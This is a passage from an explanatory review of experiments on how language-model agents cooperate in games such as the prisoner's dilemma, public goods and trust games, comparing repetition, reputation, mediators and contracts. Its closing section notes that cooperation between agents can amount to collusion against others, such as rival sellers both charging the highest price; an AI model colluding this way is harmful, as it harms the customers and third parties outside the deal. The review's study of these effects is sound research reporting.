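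The prompt told the models to maximise their total points, so Qwen's cooperation with changing partners was a clear mistake. Its partner had no memory and could not react to its moves. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns one more point each round whatever the partner does. Qwen earned 300 points over 100 rounds and could have earned 400.

Gao and Raffo also ran each condition only once per model, and they removed the history of play when they changed the partners. Some of the change in Phi's behaviour may therefore be due to chance or to the missing history.

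An older study, *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2025), found the same reversal in GPT-4. It arranged players in a ring with fixed neighbours or mixed them at random. People cooperated more with fixed neighbours, while GPT-4 cooperated more in the random groups. GPT-4 did respond to payoffs in some cases, cooperating at high rates when it had two neighbours and the benefit of cooperating was large compared with the cost. Its cooperation fell as the number of neighbours grew. GPT-3.5 cooperated around 50% of the time throughout.

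### The same payoffs in different words

A model that acts on its incentives should also keep playing the same way when only the story changes. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The study used four two-player games that differ only in how the four payoffs rank, and presented each game through five stories, about diplomats, chief executives, industry leaders, rival colleagues and friends. It collected 300 decisions for each combination of model, game and story.

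GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in a game where cooperating pays more whatever the partner does. GPT-4 mostly cooperated in the two games where mutual cooperation pays more than exploiting a cooperator and defected in the other two. This rule is sensible but incomplete, because it doesn't account for what happens if the partner defects. When the story was about friends, GPT-4 cooperated in all four games. Lorè and Heydari (2023) report in the study's preprint that GPT-4 justified this by the value of a lasting friendship, although the game description ruled out such considerations.

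GPT-4 therefore followed the payoffs better than GPT-3.5 did, but one detail of the story could override them. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reanalyzed published cooperation rates for three models in these four games. Using a deliberately conservative adjustment, it estimated that a story about friends raises cooperation by 31 percentage points more than one about business. Because this is a reanalysis, it does not show that newer models react as strongly.

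Wording also affected cooperation in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), where the prompt gave a score for how similar the partner was to the model. Models cooperated less when the prompt instead gave the equivalent score for how different the partner was, although 80% similar and 20% different mean the same thing. The general pattern persisted when the researchers replaced the numerical payoffs with a ranking of outcomes, which makes it impossible to calculate an expected payoff.

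Stating payoffs as numbers can change models' behaviour simply by making a situation look like a game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) describes realistic situations structured like well-known games. Adding explicit payoffs to these descriptions made models more self-interested. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no story, most models defected.

Familiar labels can keep models cooperating even when the payoffs change. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four open models in the prisoner's dilemma. When the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated almost every time, even after the researchers changed the payoff values or removed a hint about the equilibrium. With the labels Circle and Square, all four models mixed the two moves inconsistently. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, tended to defect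 when the prompt presented the standard game but could cooperate fully under another framing. The researchers concluded that it defected because it recognised the game, not because it calculated with the payoffs.

Familiarity with textbook games therefore doesn't shift cooperation in the same direction for all models. A model may associate the word "cooperate" with good behaviour, or the prisoner's dilemma with the standard argument for defecting, and it can act on either association without using the payoffs.

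Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor tests whether models react to a change that gives them no reason to alter their strategy. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), by some of the same researchers as the collective-risk study, did this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The scaling raises or lowers the stakes but does not change which choice gives the higher average payoff. Huynh and colleagues report that cooperation rose with the stakes in later work on such games. A change in behaviour after a change in payoffs is therefore not always evidence of strategic skill.

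*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) presents a routine check for this concern. It keeps the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed and varies the persona, instruction wording and memory format, with 30 runs per condition.

### Is a fair-share habit good enough?

Someone who deploys an agent may be happy with one that always contributes its share. This habit gave Gemini the best possible result in nearly every self-play game at risks of one half or more, and its partners could easily predict its behavior. Real risks are also rarely known as precisely as p is here.

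If a group of agents has to follow one rule whatever the risk, a cautious user would prefer contributing the fair share to contributing nothing. On average, the fair share earns each player 20 − 40p units less than contributing nothing when p is below 1/2, and 40p − 20 units more when p is above 1/2. The difference is 16 units at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. If every risk level is equally likely, both rules earn 20 units on average, but the fair share carries no chance of ending up with nothing.

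This argument assumes that all the agents follow the rule and that the group faces some risk of loss. When the risk is zero, paying the fair share wastes half of a player's money. With partners that never paid, Gemini lost about 14 units before it stopped contributing, even though its contributions could not save the group. Users who ask the agent to maximise their own payoff have a further reason to object, because Haiku and Gemini still paid the fair share at p = 0.1 under that instruction.

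In mixed groups, players need to contribute slightly more than their fair share, because they all choose at the same time and nobody can cover a last-round shortfall after seeing it. Haiku's players each contributed about one extra unit. Gemini's players contributed exactly their fair share, and their groups failed in 19 of 30 games with a single Qwen player. At p = 0.9, each failure reduced a Gemini player's expected payoff by about 18 units.

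## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

Habitual cooperation works while an agent's partners also cooperate, but a user may well tell the agent to put its own earnings first. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models that instruction, then changed the rules of four games so that cooperating could increase a model's own earnings. Because every model has the same goal, disposition should matter less here than in most earlier experiments. A model that still defects has either misjudged the new rules or did not expect its partners to follow them.

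### Four dilemmas and six models

Two of the games are familiar. In the prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner nothing. The public goods game has three players and a multiplier of 1.5. The other two need more steps of reasoning:

- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Naming 4 against a partner's 5 earns 6 instead of 5, and the same temptation to undercut leads both sellers down to 2.
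- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money while a partner decides whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if the investor pays in and the partner shares. If the partner keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. The partner always gains by keeping the returns, so an investor who foresees this holds back, and both end up with 4.

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a small open model. They ran every combination of models three times. The prompts used neutral option names, and the models answered with a probability for each option.

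### How each mechanism deters a defector

With repetition, the same players meet again, and the prompt gives an 80% chance of another round. Against a grim-trigger player, cooperating throughout is worth 10 points in this prisoner's dilemma and defecting is worth 7, as calculated earlier.

With reputation, partners change every round. The victim of a defection can't retaliate, but the defector's next partner sees its recent moves. If all later partners respond by defecting, the totals are again 10 and 7. In the simpler version, agents saw only their partner's record. A fuller version added the records of the partner's earlier partners, so an agent could recognise a justified refusal, as in the donor game.

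A mediator is a program that moves for any player who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates when both players delegate and defects when only one does. A player who defects against a delegating partner then gets 1 instead of 3, but could have earned 2 by delegating. Delegating is also safe because the mediator defects if the partner doesn't delegate, whereas a mediator that always cooperated would not provide this protection.

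A contract attaches a payment to each action. Suppose anyone who cooperates receives 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each keeps 2. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 3 but pays 2, leaving 1. A player who cooperates with a defector earns 0 but receives 2, more than the 1 point from also defecting. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does, and any payment above 1 point has this effect.

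| Mechanism | Payoff from cooperating or delegating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| None, one round | 2 | 3 |
| Repetition, partner plays grim trigger | 10 | 7 |
| Reputation, later partners punish | 10 | 7 |
| Mediator, partner delegates | 2 | 1 |
| Contract, partner cooperates | 2 | 1 |

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, everyone voted, and the proposal with the most approvals won. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

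Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can make cooperation an equilibrium, provided that, for repetition and reputation, another round is likely enough. Everyone defecting is still an equilibrium, so the mechanisms don't guarantee cooperation.

### What happened without a mechanism

In single games with no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, including Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though only about 20% in the public goods game.

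Earlier studies found defection mainly in reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that their results differ because developers now train all their models on reasoning text. The instruction to maximise one's own points is an equally good explanation. Li and Shirado gave their models no goal, and three of the models Pal and colleagues tested stopped opening with cooperation when given a similar instruction. Defecting is also the correct choice in a single prisoner's dilemma under this instruction.

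It isn't clear that GPT-4o cooperated out of generosity. In its explanations, it sometimes identified the better option but still mixed in the other one to "stay unpredictable", which makes no sense when one option is always better.

### Which mechanisms worked

The table shows how much of the possible gain the six models achieved on average, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The figures for single games come from converting the published payoffs.

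| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

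In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these percentages are also cooperation rates. The trust column measures only how often investors paid in, because the pair earns 20 points in total whenever the investor pays in, whether or not the partner shares.

Contracts did best overall, and their lead over mediators comes almost entirely from the public goods game. A typical mediator cooperates only if all three players delegate, so one player who doesn't delegate ends cooperation for the others, whereas a well-designed contract rewards each contributor separately. The proposed mediators were also worse in this game. Those from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to make delegation worthwhile, whereas 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding no matter what the others did.

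The agents voted on proposals, so a group often needed only one good one. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time.

### Why reputation did so badly

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma roughly halved when partners changed, even though reputation offers the same reward for cooperating as repetition does if partners respond to an agent's record. The models punished defection but did not reward cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, and they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. An agent that expects this has little reason to build a good record, so some of the defection may have been a sensible response to the other models.

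In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, most models other than Gemini free-rode or undercut in 50% to 100% of first rounds, before there was any record to judge. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58% of the explanations under reputation. Tewolde and colleagues add that free-riders may escape punishment more easily when partners keep changing, and that a few of them can spoil everyone else's interactions.

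The researchers also conclude that the fuller records did more harm than good. This is doubtful for the prisoner's dilemma, where both versions of reputation reach 44% cooperation when averaged over the five tested combinations of history length and continuation probability. The evidence of harm comes from the other games, especially the trust game.

The same tests give another reason to doubt that the models were considering future rounds. Cooperation under reputation tended to be higher when another round was less likely, the opposite of what would be expected from the incentives. Under repetition, it hardly changed with that probability.

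Agents in the reputation setting also had to interpret raw lists of moves. Tewolde and colleagues did not test a reputation system with built-in judgements of good and bad behaviour. In a different game, Zhu and colleagues' donors did much better with public comments that stated approval or criticism.

### Weaker and stronger models under the same rules

The next table gives each model's earnings on the same scale, averaged over the four games. Each model played the same six models, including copies of itself. A figure below zero means other models exploited it, and a figure above 100% means it gained from contract payments.

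| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation, partner's record only | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 9% | 63% | 28% | 87% | 106% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13% | 65% | 20% | 85% | 114% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 62% | 38% | 86% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 59% | 33% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 9% | 54% | 40% | 58% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | −13% | 50% | 34% | 24% | 45% |

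The mediator separates weak models from strong ones most clearly. Delegating to the mediator described above never earns less than defecting and sometimes earns more, so a selfish player who understands the rules should delegate. GPT-4o and Qwen often did not delegate. GPT-5.2 earned three times as much of the possible gain as GPT-4o, an older model from the same developer.

Under repetition, the gap between those two models was only 9 points, and all six models earned between 1.70 and 1.82 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma. Even the weaker models could sustain a good deal of cooperation in this well-known game.

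Reputation partly reversed the order, with Qwen earning most and the two Gemini versions least. Qwen's higher earnings don't mean that it cooperated more. In the public goods game with fuller records, Qwen averaged 1.15 points and Gemini with reasoning averaged 0.95. Gemini was guaranteed 1 point if it kept its endowment, so it was evidently contributing to groups that gave little back.

Contracts can also disadvantage a capable model. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points and Qwen 1.78. The average across all models was 1.44, close to the maximum average of 1.5, which is reached when everyone contributes. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The amounts varied widely between repetitions, but payments that encourage cooperation can evidently leave one of the cooperators worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

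Turning reasoning on made little difference for Gemini under repetition, mediators or contracts, even though the version without reasoning had to answer with no explanation. At least one of the stronger models could therefore outperform the weaker ones without writing out its reasoning.

Overly complex mechanisms may confuse weaker models. The researchers also ran the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Both get 5 points if they hunt the stag together, a player who hunts it alone gets nothing, and hunting a hare guarantees 3. With contracts, Claude earned 4.75 points, up from 3.53 without them, while Qwen stayed at about 3.5. Repetition raised Qwen's average to 4.9.

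These results support the idea that capability helps once the rules make cooperation advantageous, particularly when the rules are new to the model. However, the comparison includes only two weaker models, and GPT-4o's unusual tendency to randomise accounts for part of the gap.

### Selecting the models that earn more

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users switching to models with higher payoffs. They started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of those with higher payoffs, using the payoffs already measured. At their learning rate of 0.1, a model whose payoff stays 0.05 points above another's ends with a share about e⁵, or 148, times as large, so even small payoff differences largely determine the final shares.

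| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain, equal mix | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 69% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o sometimes cooperated, lost points by doing so, and disappeared. When a mechanism was added, models that cooperated well with each other took over. The average rose most with repetition in the public goods game, from 1.17 points to 1.50. The low starting average therefore came mostly from mixed groups, and at least one model could cooperate almost perfectly with copies of itself.

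The simulation selected only among six existing models, none of which was built to exploit the others. It included no new strategies and no agents trained to find loopholes in a contract. It also left out reputation, because an agent's payoff under that mechanism depends on a changing series of partners. The near-perfect figures show that the mechanisms reward the cooperative models in this set, but an agent built to exploit others would be a harder test.

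### Telling models how alike they are

Another approach gives models information about their partner without changing the game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, nine models played a single prisoner's dilemma after reading that their partner's decision-making was, say, 70% similar to their own.

Suppose a model treats the score s as the chance that its partner makes the same choice, and assumes that the partner otherwise cooperates with a fixed probability q. Cooperating earns 2s + 2q(1 − s) on average, and defecting earns s + (1 + 2q)(1 − s). The difference is 2s − 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%, whatever q is.

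Evidential decision theorists accept this argument because a player's own choice is evidence about what a similar partner will do. Causal decision theorists reject it because the choice has no effect on the partner, and defecting earns 1 point more whatever the partner does. Defecting at a score of 100% is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The scores then had very different effects:

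- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but not at all at the highest scores. In one explanation at 100%, it reasoned that two identical players would both see that defection is the better option.
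- GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

The researchers tested Gemini at four levels of reasoning effort. The overall pattern held, but the switch from defection to cooperation was most gradual at low effort and very sharp at high effort, close to the 50% rule. More reasoning made Gemini follow the calculation more precisely, but not more or less cooperative overall.

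Several models also responded sensibly to the payoffs. The theoretical threshold fell to 20% when a partner's cooperation was worth 3 points more, and to 10% when it was worth 8 points more. With these payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always once scores reached 10% to 30%. The models did worse with three players. The theoretical threshold in the public goods game is also 50%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Haiku never contributed.

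The scores are easy to abuse, though, because a partner could exploit any of these models with a made-up number. Gemini and Haiku responded to a high score even when the prompt explained that it came from random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of trials, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

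Cooperation was about 72% when the researchers calculated real scores from the models' answers to moral or personality questions, and 2% when they used a difficult knowledge exam, on which the models agreed much less. The paper ranks the 72% result just above mediators, but it compares a prisoner's dilemma with CoopEval's average over four games. In CoopEval's own prisoner's dilemma, contracts, mediators and repetition all exceeded 72%, though with a different set of models.

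### Who enforces the rules?

Contracts and mediators depend on enforcement, which the experiments build in. Outside the experiments, somebody must observe what each player did, collect the payments, and make sure the mediator follows its announced rule. A marketplace that runs its agents' transactions might do this, but agents from rival companies or different countries may have nobody they all trust. Without enforcement, players can't rely on a promised payment, and defecting remains the better choice. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that players often can't transfer what they value, for instance when an object matters more to its owner than to anybody else.

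Contracts and mediators can work without perfect enforcement. If a contract's payment of x points goes through with probability e, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is better on average when ex is above 1. A 2-point payment must go through more than 50% of the time, and a 5-point payment more than 20%. But larger payments also mean that players can lose more points under a badly written contract, as Claude's losses suggest. A mediator still deters defection if it mistakenly cooperates with a defector less than half the time. Each player gains only 1 point from cooperation, however, so a fee above 1 point would remove the reason to use either mechanism.

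Repetition is the obvious alternative because it needs no outside authority, only partners who meet again and remember each other. It achieved 77% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, not far behind contracts and mediators, but only 33% in the public goods game, where contracts reached 88%. The need for an enforcer is therefore a stronger objection in groups, where contracts improved on repetition more than they did in pairs.

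An enforcer may also have reason to refuse. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can be collusion at the expense of others. In their traveler's dilemma, for example, two competing sellers cooperate by both charging the highest price.
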